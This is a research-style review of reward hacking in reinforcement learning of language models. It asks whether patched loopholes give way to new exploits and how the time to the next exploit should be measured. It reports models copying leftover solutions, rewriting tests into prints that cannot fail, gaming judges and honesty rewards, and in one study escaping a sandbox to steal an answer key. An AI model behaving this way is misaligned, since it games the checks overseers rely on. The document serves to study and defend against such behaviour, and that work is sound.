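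The new wording clarifies the task but leaves the loophole open, because the engine is still on the machine and a win with its help still scores. Reinforcement learning could well bring the exploit back, since honest play lost every game and so would get no reward. With one of Hoang's wordings, Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. At that rate, about 57% of groups of eight rollouts would include at least one that used it, and if that rollout won, GRPO would strongly reinforce it. The five attempts with the full definition are too few to rule out a similar rate. To close the loophole, researchers would have to remove the engine or give no reward for games in which the model used it.

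Clarifying the task still helps, because it settles what counts as an exploit. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine and on one of the other 145. For some of the nine, there was almost no other way to pass. Researchers should resolve such ambiguities before the first round.

### Sorting exploits into classes

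Researchers can compare a handful of exploits by hand, but they need an automatic method for thousands of rollouts. One option is to use a model as the judge, as Liu and colleagues did to decide whether a policy's strategy relied on the same weakness that a known patch closes. The model agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, and its errors included both false matches and missed matches. People also find this judgment hard. Two annotators agreed on only 83% of the pairs, and a third settled the rest.

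Small error rates add up when a judge compares each exploit with many earlier ones. If the judge wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, it would match a truly new exploit to at least one of 20 old ones 64% of the time. The count of new exploits would then be far too low.

Judging models also identify some kinds of exploit better than others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial coding sessions covering 54 categories of exploit. Their scores for naming the category of an exploit they had detected ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for tampering with tests, but were 0.4 or lower for exploits that depended on context, such as using leaked information. More recent judges may be better at this, but they still disagree about labels. In *Incident-Arena*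 (2026), four judging models agreed more closely on how suspicious a run was than on its category.

A distance threshold is easier to reproduce, but the distance measure must track the flaw. Even the two-metre rule for hockey shots did not at first record goals scored without a shot. Distance between texts is a poor measure for code, because a policy can rewrite a whole program and keep the same exploit, or change one file name and exploit something else.

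Fixed detectors are the most consistent option when researchers know the likely exploits in advance. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules for 14 families of empty answers. The rules matched all 6,123 labels in a collection of known examples, and they matched human annotators' labels on all 150 responses in a separate check. But the rules can't identify an exploit outside the 14 families.

The number of new exploits also depends on how exploits are grouped into families. Lyu and colleagues put a bare claim that the answer is correct in one family if the policy writes it in HTML, another if it is in LaTeX and a third if it is in French. When they blocked the policy's original phrase in two runs, the policy switched each time to a phrase from another family, which counts as a new exploit under their classification. Both new phrases were arguably variants of the old exploit, because they relied on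 the same flaw: the judge still accepted answers that contained no mathematics.

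## Does training find another exploit after each patch?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the phrase their policy was exploiting, the policy switched to another, but they patched each run only once, so their results don't show whether this would continue over many patches. The best evidence so far comes from Liu and colleagues' SocioHack, a collection of simulated rule systems in which every successful exploit leads to a new patch. Exploits kept appearing through as many as 100 patching iterations. However, many of the later ones used the same mechanism as earlier ones, and the study gives only modest evidence that training found more than repeated sampling would have.

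### How SocioHack applies its patches

SocioHack contains 72 rule systems, including ones for airline tickets, drug patents and the salary cap in American basketball. Each environment gives the policy a set of regulations, a role and a list of ways to win or lose points. In the airline environment, the policy plays a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. The prompt sets a high score as the goal and does not mention loopholes.

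The policy writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, then identifies the actions in the plan, their effects and the points they earn. The policy is given the regulations and the scoring rules, but not the list of possible actions or the rules that determine their effects.

Thirty-two of the environments reproduce real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. The other 40 contain planted loopholes. Of these, 20 are set in realistic institutions and 20 move the same rules into invented worlds such as magical academies.

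Each training iteration consists of six rollouts and one policy update. Gemini 3 Flash then writes a rule against each successful exploit, and the rule is added to the prompt for the next iteration. For example, the traveller might save money through hidden-city ticketing, booking a cheaper flight that continues beyond the real destination and getting off at the stopover. The next prompt might forbid travellers to skip the last leg.

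The rules also affect the reward. A rollout that breaks one gets zero, however many points its plan would have earned. A rollout that obeys them all gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus a rank score between 0 and 1 that depends on how it compares with the other valid rollouts in its group. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. If two of six rollouts break a rule, one sets a new record and the ranks are evenly spaced, the calculation looks like this:

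| Rollout | Validity score | Rank score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule (two rollouts) | 0 | none | 0 | −0.75 |
| Valid, lowest score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Valid, second lowest | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| Valid, second highest | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | +0.42 |
| Valid, new record | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.25 |

The rank score matters once the best exploits are closed, because it still gives a poor plan a positive advantage if the other plans in its group are worse. Training can therefore continue long after the policy has stopped reaching new high scores.

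SocioHack patches continuously within a single run instead of retraining from scratch after each patch, so the policy keeps what it has learned. This produces many patches with little compute, but only six rollouts separate one set of patches from the next. No patch is tested over a fixed training budget, so the study can't give a rediscovery rate. Each main run also lasted only ten iterations, or 60 rollouts, less than a thousandth of the number Lyu and colleagues used in a run.

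### How much of this is due to training?

In the 32 historical environments, the policy's plans matched 61.25% of the missing amendments (the *recall*). About nine in ten of its plans exploited a weakness that a real amendment had closed (a *precision* of 90.85%).

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that also use 60 rollouts but never update the model. Best-of-N sampling generates all 60 plans in one pass, without patches. Iterated prompting adds new patches to the prompt after every iteration, as in training. Evolutionary search keeps a population of high-scoring plans and asks the model to combine and alter them.

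| Method | Recall from first strategy found | Recall from all strategies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterated prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Iterated prompting is the most useful comparison because it isolates the effect of updating the model. Its recall was 18 percentage points lower than that of training, which suggests that a list of closed loopholes is not enough for a model to find new ones.

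Liu and colleagues conclude that the training updates keep leading the search to unexplored weaknesses. Their figures support this only in part. About two-thirds of the gap in recall between training and iterated prompting is already there at the first strategy, before any exploit has led to a patch. After that, recall rose by 17 points with training and by 11 with iterated prompting, so only about six points of the advantage could come from better searching after patches. Some of the early gap may be chance, since a strategy found in the first iteration comes before any update.

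Recall can start so high because one plan may match many amendments. In the airline environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten. It combined hidden-city ticketing with several precautions, including taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the ticketed destination, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to unusual bookings. Recall therefore measures the share of amendments that the plans match between them, not how often the policy finds a new exploit after losing an old one.

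The best-of-N sampling result complicates the study's conclusion. Best-of-N used neither patches nor updates, yet its recall was 11 points higher than that of iterated prompting, and training beat it by only 7.5 points. Adding patches to the prompt seems to have made the untrained model worse at finding loopholes, perhaps because a long list of prohibitions led it to write more cautious plans.

Training had a smaller advantage, or none, in the planted environments. In the realistic ones, its recall was 51.95%, slightly below evolutionary search at 52.39% and above iterated prompting at 46.46%. In the fictional ones, its recall was 52.10%, compared with 50.92% for iterated prompting and 60.60% for best-of-N sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that these environments concentrate on one planted loophole, so little is left to find once it is discovered. That could explain why training's advantage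 was small, but not why best-of-N sampling did 8.5 points better in the fictional environments.

None of the comparisons trains the policy without patches. Such a run would show whether the patches lead the policy to new loopholes or it would have found them anyway.

The drug-patent environment is the clearest example of one exploit following another. The first patch, like a law Congress passed in 2003, stopped drug companies from using repeated 30-month stays to delay a generic competitor. The next patches limited settlements that delay generic drugs, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted extending exclusivity by reformulating a drug, and Congress had debated such restrictions but not enacted them by 2026. The trained policy thus exploited the loopholes in roughly the order that lawmakers and judges dealt with them. But this is one environment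 out of 32, and the model's original training data may have included this history.

### A hundred iterations

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five historical environments. Scores mostly peaked early, while the number of exploits kept rising.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
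| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

In the airline environment, the most profitable plan appeared at iteration 0, before training had changed the policy. The policy later found dozens more loopholes, but none earned as much. One would expect this if patches close the most profitable exploits first and leave the policy with the rest. In the ice-hockey study by Fuchs and colleagues, by contrast, new strategies became rare within 30 rounds.

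The counts probably overstate how many different weaknesses the policy found. Together, the 65 airline loopholes matched only seven of the ten amendments, fewer than the single plan described earlier. If each loophole had relied on a separate flaw, they would probably have matched more amendments, although some may have been real weaknesses that regulators never addressed.

In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the policy kept the underlying exploit and adapted its plans to the wording of each new rule. In an invented example, a rule might forbid travellers to "skip a flight to save money". The next plan might have the traveller book the same ticket and "end the journey early for personal reasons". A model that checks the plan against the literal rule could accept it, even though the traveller still gets off at the stopover. Under the earlier definitions, this is a variant that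 got past a narrow patch.

The patches had some effect. At the last iteration, the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments and 17%, or one rollout in six, in the airline environment. Some runs may have been close to stalling, because none of their rollouts earned any reward. Six rollouts are too few to tell whether the low pass rates were a lasting change or one bad iteration.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues pooled the strategies from the different methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning lasted markedly longer than those from evolutionary search. Combining several loopholes in one plan would have this effect, because closing one leaves the others available. In the airline plan, for instance, if hidden-city tickets were banned, the traveller could still shop around for lower fuel surcharges.

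Liu and colleagues also tried heavier penalties. Multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed total recall. Making the policy's output less varied in three of the environments lowered average recall from 0.70 to 0.57, the largest reduction from any training change they tested. However, this also restricts the search for honest solutions, which would be a serious drawback in ordinary training.

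### Can the simulator and the judge be trusted?

Models determine almost every number in the study. Gemini 3 Flash reads the plans, calculates their scores, writes the patches and judges which plans match an amendment. The model being trained could therefore exploit Gemini's mistakes instead of the regulations.

To test the first step, human annotators checked whether Gemini had correctly identified the actions in 64 plans. They accepted its reading in 89.8% of their judgements, or 85.9% without the plans in which Gemini found no action. A false reading in roughly one case out of seven could let a policy earn points for actions it never proposed.

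Liu and colleagues also asked the policy model to predict which of two plans would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time over 441 pairs, each shown in both orders, and tended to pick whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the policy was not exploiting the simulator's preferences. The test is weak, because reinforcement learning strengthens high-scoring plans whether or not the model can predict their scores.

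The judging model sometimes labels compliance as exploitation. For example, one amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes, and the model labeled a plan that removed the ticks as exploiting this loophole. Humans checked 50 matches and found three with this kind of error, so the precision figure is probably a little too high.

The answer key is also incomplete, because it lists only loopholes that regulators noticed and closed. In the fictional environments, 32.6% of the trained policy's distinct plans matched nothing in the key, compared with 24.9% for iterated prompting. In the historical environments, the two methods were nearly equal, at 12.8% and 11.3%. Liu and colleagues call this novelty but caution that such plans need a check for feasibility. A model rated the trained policy's plans in the fictional environments at 1.855 out of 4 for feasibility on average, so a fair number of the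 "new" loopholes may not work.

### Patches during real training runs

Developers of commercial and research models also patch loopholes during training, using far more computation than SocioHack did. They usually describe the exploit and the fix in detail but report little about what the policy did afterwards.

In *Maco-RL*, a typical case, the policy had to add features to existing software, but some environments still contained the finished code. The policy copied it from build folders and other leftover files. In one early run, it did this in 12.33% of all rollouts on these tasks, and those rollouts made up 42.84% of the ones that earned any reward. The developers deleted the leftover copies, removed the parts of the version history that revealed solutions, and protected the test files. *Maco-RL* does not report how often the policy copied code after these changes, so it is unclear whether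 the policy began to write its own code or found another copy.

Models may look for an answer even after it has been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, nearly every model tested in an environment with the solution removed searched for it, first in the version history and then across the rest of the file system. The models weren't trained in that environment, so the study can't show whether they would search less once searching stopped earning reward.

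*Maco-RL* gives a fuller history of its other problem, the lenient judging model that let malformed tool calls through on office tasks. One rollout at step 93 received full marks even though the software had rejected its output 90 times. Two steps later, every office rollout used for training contained such errors, and reward soon collapsed. The developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the rules, then had to do both twice more.

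| Training resumed from | Main change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each formatting error | Performance declined again by step 146 |
| Step 130 | Cut the maximum length from 150 turns to 50 | Reward collapsed again by step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call | Training stayed stable to step 270 |

This was a sequence of patching and retraining, but the same failure returned each time. The failure may not have been an exploit, because malformed calls prevented the policy from using its tools, and the policy received less reward once they had spread. The developers also discuss it separately from reward hacking.

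The timing is still useful for planning experiments. The failure took 76 steps to return after the first repair and 57 after the second, so a team that checked for only 50 steps would have declared both repairs successful. The third repair lasted at least 100 steps, which is better evidence of success but doesn't guarantee that the failure won't return later.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier checkpoint because of a problem that was more clearly reward hacking (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The policy had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks the policy learned this in environments whose prompts did include one. The policy also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers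 and caveats.

Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these behaviours and changed the environments to prevent them. This is close to the design a patch-and-retrain experiment needs, because the rollback removes the learned behaviour and the patch removes the reward for it. But Anthropic does not report whether either behaviour came back or whether the policy learned another exploit.

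Many flaws remained in the training environments after the rollback. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It returned the flagged environments to training only after they were repaired. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. An exploit that seems to have survived a repair may therefore come from an environment that nobody repaired.

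Anthropic researchers later trained a model in 80 production environments that they knew were hackable, without fixing them (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The model learned to exploit the loopholes. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal an answer key, whereas the model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

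This experiment trained a model only on the 80 unpatched environments. A full patch-and-retrain comparison would also repair them, train the same starting model on the repaired versions for equally long, and count the exploits that appeared. One of the researchers, who has seen such runs, says reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when a company does a great deal of reinforcement learning. But without results from the repaired environments, it is difficult to say how often a repair fails.

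### Why anecdotes can't give a rate

Stories of repairs that led to new exploits circulated among researchers long before language models. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, including a game of hide-and-seek in which agents began exploiting quirks of the game's physics after researchers enclosed the arena. Sixteen are new, firsthand accounts from the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, and the collectors contacted some of the people involved to check details.

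This care makes the individual stories more reliable, but they aren't a representative sample. Dharna and colleagues were looking for cases in which AI systems surprised their makers. A repair that simply worked would not qualify, and few researchers would think it worth writing up.

Selective publication can make new exploits seem much more common than they are. Suppose researchers make 1,000 repairs and 100 of them lead to a new exploit. If half of those 100 cases are published, but only 1% of the 900 successful repairs are, readers will find 50 cases of recurrence and nine of success. About 85% of the published cases will then show a new exploit, although the true rate is 10%.

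Technical reports may be biased in the opposite direction. Developers generally publish the run that worked, so their reports tend to end with a repair that held, as *Maco-RL* does. A team that abandons an environment after several failed repairs may never mention it. Since nobody knows the size of either bias, combining the two kinds of source would not produce a reliable estimate.

Developers could answer this question much better with records they may already keep. For example, Avalon-M1's developers could check whether the policy exploited the same environment again within 100 steps after each fix that closed a loophole, and publish the result either way.

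## How is the time or compute to the next exploit measured?

When researchers report that a policy found another exploit 100 steps after a patch, the figure depends on when they consider the exploit to have started and how much training each step includes. An average over several runs also depends on how they treat runs where no exploit appeared.

### When does an exploit start?

Exploits usually spread gradually, so the measured onset depends on the threshold used to define it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the onset changes with the threshold. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer medical questions, and a judging model scored its answers against a list of criteria. In each run, they created a known loophole by adding up to 0.5 to the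 reward if an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise.

They defined onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had reached their thresholds. They then repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Most common onset (step) | Earliest to latest onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
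| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

In four runs, changing the threshold moved the onset by 14 steps or less. In the format run, it moved the onset by 142 steps because the policy adopted the format slowly. In a run like that, a 100-step delay caused by a patch would be smaller than the effect of changing the threshold.

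Whether a run has an onset at all can also depend on the threshold. Lyu and colleagues found nine onsets in their 24 core runs with their usual rule, a rise of five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. Halving the required rise gave ten onsets, and also requiring it at only one evaluation gave 12.

The interval between evaluations limits precision too. Lyu and colleagues tested their policies every 10 steps, and their two effective patches delayed exploitation by 10 and 20 steps. An observed delay of 10 steps could be a true delay of anywhere from just above zero to just under 20. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes evaluations every 20 steps, which would have recorded a 10-step delay as either zero or 20.

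Both rules require a detector for the exploit. *Rubric Dropout* uses a more general signal, the gap between the scores that the training judge and a stronger judge give the same answers. If the gap widens during training, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge shifts the gap by a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect whether the gap widens. The gap doesn't identify the exploit, though, so researchers would still have to read the answers to know whether it was new.

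Researchers can also try to estimate afterwards, from the training logs, when an exploit began. Wang and colleagues used a language-model agent that had access to the answers and total scores but not the bonus. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the format run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the exploit in three runs.

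### Steps, rollouts and compute

Training steps differ in size between studies, and processor hours depend on the hardware, the software and the length of the model's answers. Lyu and colleagues' runs all lasted 300 steps, but they took 2.7 hours on average when an exploit took over and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, because the exploit produced very short, empty answers.

Another option is to count how many times the policy earned reward through an exploit before onset. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, this count was between 234 and 804. If a patched run takes twice as many steps to reach onset but about the same number of rewarded exploits, the policy probably came across the new exploit less often and didn't need more reinforcement to learn it.

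For comparing models of different sizes, the most useful units are rollouts and floating-point operations, the individual calculations a processor performs. A larger model needs more operations for every word it reads or writes. Suppose a small model finds an exploit after 40,000 rollouts, and a model ten times its size finds it after 10,000 rollouts of the same length. The large model needed a quarter of the rollouts but about 2.5 times the computation. A study of model size should report both units, because the model that needs fewer rollouts may still use more computation.

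| Unit | Main weakness | Suitable for comparing model sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Number of rollouts per step varies | Only with identical training settings |
| Rollouts | Ignores the cost of each attempt | Yes, for number of attempts |
| Rewarded exploits | Requires a detector for the exploit | Yes, for how much reinforcement is needed |
| Processor hours | Depends on hardware and answer length | Only roughly, on the same hardware |
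| Floating-point operations | Researchers must decide whether to include the verifier's computation | Yes, for total cost |

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, on three sizes of the same model and measures the attacks by the computation they used. Attacks on larger models took more computation, but the larger models were not correspondingly more robust. Similarly, a patch could seem to last longer for a large policy just because each attempt takes more computation.

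### Runs that end without an exploit

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in two settings where no exploit appeared. They suspect that the rewarded features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. Statisticians call such runs *censored* because the onset, if there is one, comes after the last observed step.

Leaving these runs out makes exploits seem to arrive sooner than they do. The table below shows eight invented runs after a patch. The budget is 300 steps, and one run crashes at step 120 because of a hardware fault.

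| Step | Runs under observation | Event | Estimated share of runs still free of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | Onset | 87.5% |
| 60 | 7 | Onset | 75% |
| 100 | 6 | Onset | 62.5% |
| 120 | 5 | Crash | 62.5% |
| 160 | 4 | Onset | 46.9% |
| 240 | 3 | Onset | 31.3% |
| 300 | 2 | Budget ends for both runs | 31.3% |

The naive mean over the five runs with an onset is (40 + 60 + 100 + 160 + 240) / 5 = 120 steps. It leaves out one run that crashed at step 120 without an exploit and two that still had none at step 300.

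The last column is the *survival curve*. Its value at each onset is the previous share times the fraction of observed runs that remain free of exploits. At step 160, this is 62.5% × 3/4 = 46.9%. The calculation includes the crashed run only up to step 120. The estimated median time to the next exploit is step 160, when the curve first falls below 50%.

The *hazard* is the rate at which runs that are still free of exploits reach onset. The eight runs had five onsets in a combined 1,320 steps of observation, so the average hazard was about 0.38 onsets per 100 steps. If the hazard stays constant, the expected wait is 1,320 / 5 = 264 steps, more than twice the naive mean.

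The naive mean can make a better patch look worse. If a stronger patch prevented the onsets at steps 160 and 240, so that those two runs also reached step 300 without an exploit, the naive mean would fall from 120 to 67 steps, as though the policy now found exploits faster. The survival curve would end at 62.5% instead of 31.3%, and the hazard would fall to about 0.20 per 100 steps, so both would correctly show an improvement.

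These methods assume that runs are lost for reasons unrelated to exploitation. This is usually true of hardware faults. But if engineers stop a run because its reward is rising suspiciously fast, the run was probably close to exploitation, and treating it as an ordinary censored run would make the patch look more effective than it is.

A few runs without onset are also only weak evidence of a long average wait. Lyu and colleagues trained three control policies without planting any empty phrases, and none reached onset in 300 steps. If the hazard is constant, these 900 combined steps rule out only an average wait shorter than about 300 steps, at 95% confidence.

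When there are several exploit classes, the first to appear can hide the others, because the policy rarely tries anything else once one exploit fills most rollouts. Lyu and colleagues therefore treated all other classes in a run as censored from the time the first one appeared, and estimated a separate hazard for each class. This hazard rose steeply with a class's exposure before training.

### Exploits return when honest reward is scarce

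*From Rebound to Remedy* reports timings for two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, that could rewrite their own tests. On each task, a program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing every test. The prompt never suggested rewriting the tests.

For roughly the first ten steps, both models often wrote new tests that their own programs failed. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, which were of medium or high difficulty. They then replaced the tests with simple print statements that couldn't fail. Each model followed this pattern with all five random seeds. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests on 99.9% of new problems where it could edit them, and Llama did so on 78.9%.

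Exploitation would start at the first step if attempts to rewrite the tests count, but at about step 25 if only rewarded exploits count. Researchers applied no patch in this study, but the effect was similar to that of a patch because one way of rewriting the tests earned no reward and the policy eventually found another that did.

The researchers suspected that the models went back to rewriting tests because honest solutions earned too little reward, so they mixed in easier problems. Phi-4-mini could solve enough of these and did not go back to rewriting tests during the run, while Llama solved fewer and did. Phi-4-mini's run is censored, because the model might still have gone back after the last step.

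In a second experiment, the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each update of the policy. Each step had 256 rollouts, and the limit ranged from 50 correct ones down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests. The loophole stayed the same, so the amount the policy could gain from correct solutions must have affected the timing.

Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect with judging models. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. This fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. In the first ten steps, a rewarded exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

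Task difficulty has to stay the same from round to round, or a change in difficulty may look like an effect of the patch. Difficulty can change even when the problems stay the same, because a patch may reject some correct solutions and a policy that continues from the previous round has had more practice. Researchers should use the same problems in every round and report how often the starting policy solves them under the patched verifier.

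Factors other than difficulty also influence timing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, exploits generally appeared later when the rewarded feature was less common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. Self-praise had the weakest association with good answers and took longest to emerge, though this pattern comes from only six runs.

### Compute per attack in Go

The most detailed record of compute per new attack comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human, but researchers had previously trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

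In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair this weakness over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo. They measured compute in GPU-days, the work one graphics processor does in a day.

| Round | GPU-days to repair KataGo | GPU-days to train the next adversary | Highest search level in adversary training |
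|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The search level is roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before a move, and a higher level makes it stronger.

Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to find attacks on KataGo as to repair it against them. But the figures for individual rounds don't show how long each repair held, because they had no consistent rule for when to end a round. They ended rounds 1 and 2 at a high search level, cut rounds 4 and 5 short because progress was slow, and gave rounds 6 and 8 a roughly fixed amount of training.

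One could instead define success as winning 75% of training games at search level 256. By that standard, the adversary succeeded in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the other five rounds are censored. Round 6 would count as more than 304 GPU-days, so its repair may have held longer than the one in round 2, where the adversary needed at most 439 GPU-days.

The compute figures also reflect the researchers' own choices. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a poor choice of training opponents wasted 420 GPU-days in round 4. In the same round they changed a setting that probably made KataGo play better during training.

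To test the final version of KataGo, researchers trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint, without access to the versions in between. After 500 GPU-days it won more than 60% of games at search level 256. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo. But at level 4,096 the new adversary won only 4% of games and stopped improving, whereas the original attack had quickly begun to work at high levels. The repairs therefore made KataGo quicker to exploit at level 256 but harder to exploit at level 4,096.

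The new adversary had used 1,401 GPU-days by then. Tseng and colleagues recommend dividing the attack's compute by the compute used to train the system under attack, which gives a unitless ratio. That ratio is about 5% here, but most of KataGo's training took place before the repairs began. The attack used about five times as much compute as the repairs, which took 282 GPU-days. Researchers who report a ratio need to state what the denominator includes.

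Progress was also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against high levels of search. A long stretch without progress is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and a hazard estimated early in a run may be wrong later.

All these figures come from a separate adversary trained only to beat KataGo. In a patch-and-retrain experiment, the policy can also earn reward by doing its task, so it may take longer to find an exploit or never find one.

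One of the adversaries seemed to exploit a flaw in its own training. Games ended after 900 moves, and the training program scored the unfinished board. By 475 GPU-days, Tseng and colleagues had noticed the adversary dragging out many games to this limit, perhaps to be scored while it was temporarily ahead. At 632 GPU-days they began to count such games as losses, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. Stalling was still penalized less than a crushing defeat. At 836 GPU-days they penalized it more than any defeat, and the share fell to zero. The study gives the time of each repair but not when the stalling began, which may have been well before anyone noticed it.

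*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that when defenders doubled the compute used to train a language model against attacks, attackers needed less than double their previous compute to keep the same success rate. The attackers' advantage shrank as the models grew. These attacks searched for harmful inputs to a finished model, so the results don't show how quickly a policy would learn an exploit during training.

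### How long does a repaired reward model last?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to see how long a policy can train on it before reward hacking begins. Their method for repairing reward models, Adv-RM, first trains an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. It then adds about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trains a new reward model from scratch.

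The researchers attacked and retrained the reward model twice, after which their attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies trained on the retrained reward model then kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model, as measured by separate judging models. This is good evidence that the retraining delayed exploitation, because these policies weren't trained specifically to attack the reward model.

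The delay is less precise than the onsets in the previous studies, because Bukharin and colleagues inferred it from the judges' scores and did not set a threshold for any particular exploit. A policy may start exploiting the reward model while still improving in other ways, so its overall score falls only when the harm outweighs the improvement. The end of the attacks is also censored, because another attacker might have succeeded in a third round. Adv-RM would miss any bad answer that both reward models scored highly.

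The full procedure that produced the delay took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. A fair comparison would test other uses of the extra 448 GPU-hours, such as collecting more human preferences or repairing the reward model again after the policy starts to exploit it.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes later experiments in which policies tended to drift less from the starting model when they were trained with adversarially trained reward models. Less drift is consistent with less reward hacking, but a policy also drifts as it gets better at its task, so the amount of drift doesn't show when reward hacking began.

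## Can the next exploit be predicted before training?

If researchers knew which loophole a policy would exploit next, they could close it before another training run. In a small experiment with known exploits, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted the first exploit of a run in every case. After a patch, they were right in three of four runs, but their method doesn't predict which exploit will dominate later in a run. *SimHack*, a simulator, forecasts when exploitation will take over but not which exploit will be used.

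### Exposure

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy tries it and the verifier accepts it. A judge that accepts a lone "{" as the answer to every problem does no harm if the policy never writes one. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two quantities that researchers can measure before training. *Propensity* is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that contain the exploit. The *false-positive rate* is how often the verifier accepts the exploit as correct. Their product is the exploit's *exposure*:

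exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Suppose each step has 256 rollouts, the policy answers with only "Thought process:" in 4% of them, and the judge accepts that answer 61% of the time:

256 × 0.04 × 0.61 ≈ 6.2 rewarded exploits per step

If onset takes 400 of these, which is within the range Lyu and colleagues observed, the policy should reach it in 400 / 6.2 ≈ 64 steps.

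Real onsets come sooner because propensity rises during training, as each rewarded exploit makes the policy a little more likely to try it again. If propensity grew by 2% of its value at every step, the policy would collect its 400 rewards by about step 42, when it would be using the exploit in about 9% of rollouts. In the main runs, the policies collected rewards 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as expected from their starting exposure.

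Lyu and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a curve to the onsets they observed:

onset step ≈ 281 / (rewarded exploits per step)^1.03

At 6.2 rewarded exploits per step, the curve predicts onset at step 43, with a 90% window from about step 23 to step 80. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling the rate of rewarded exploits roughly halves the time to onset.

### The test with planted exploits

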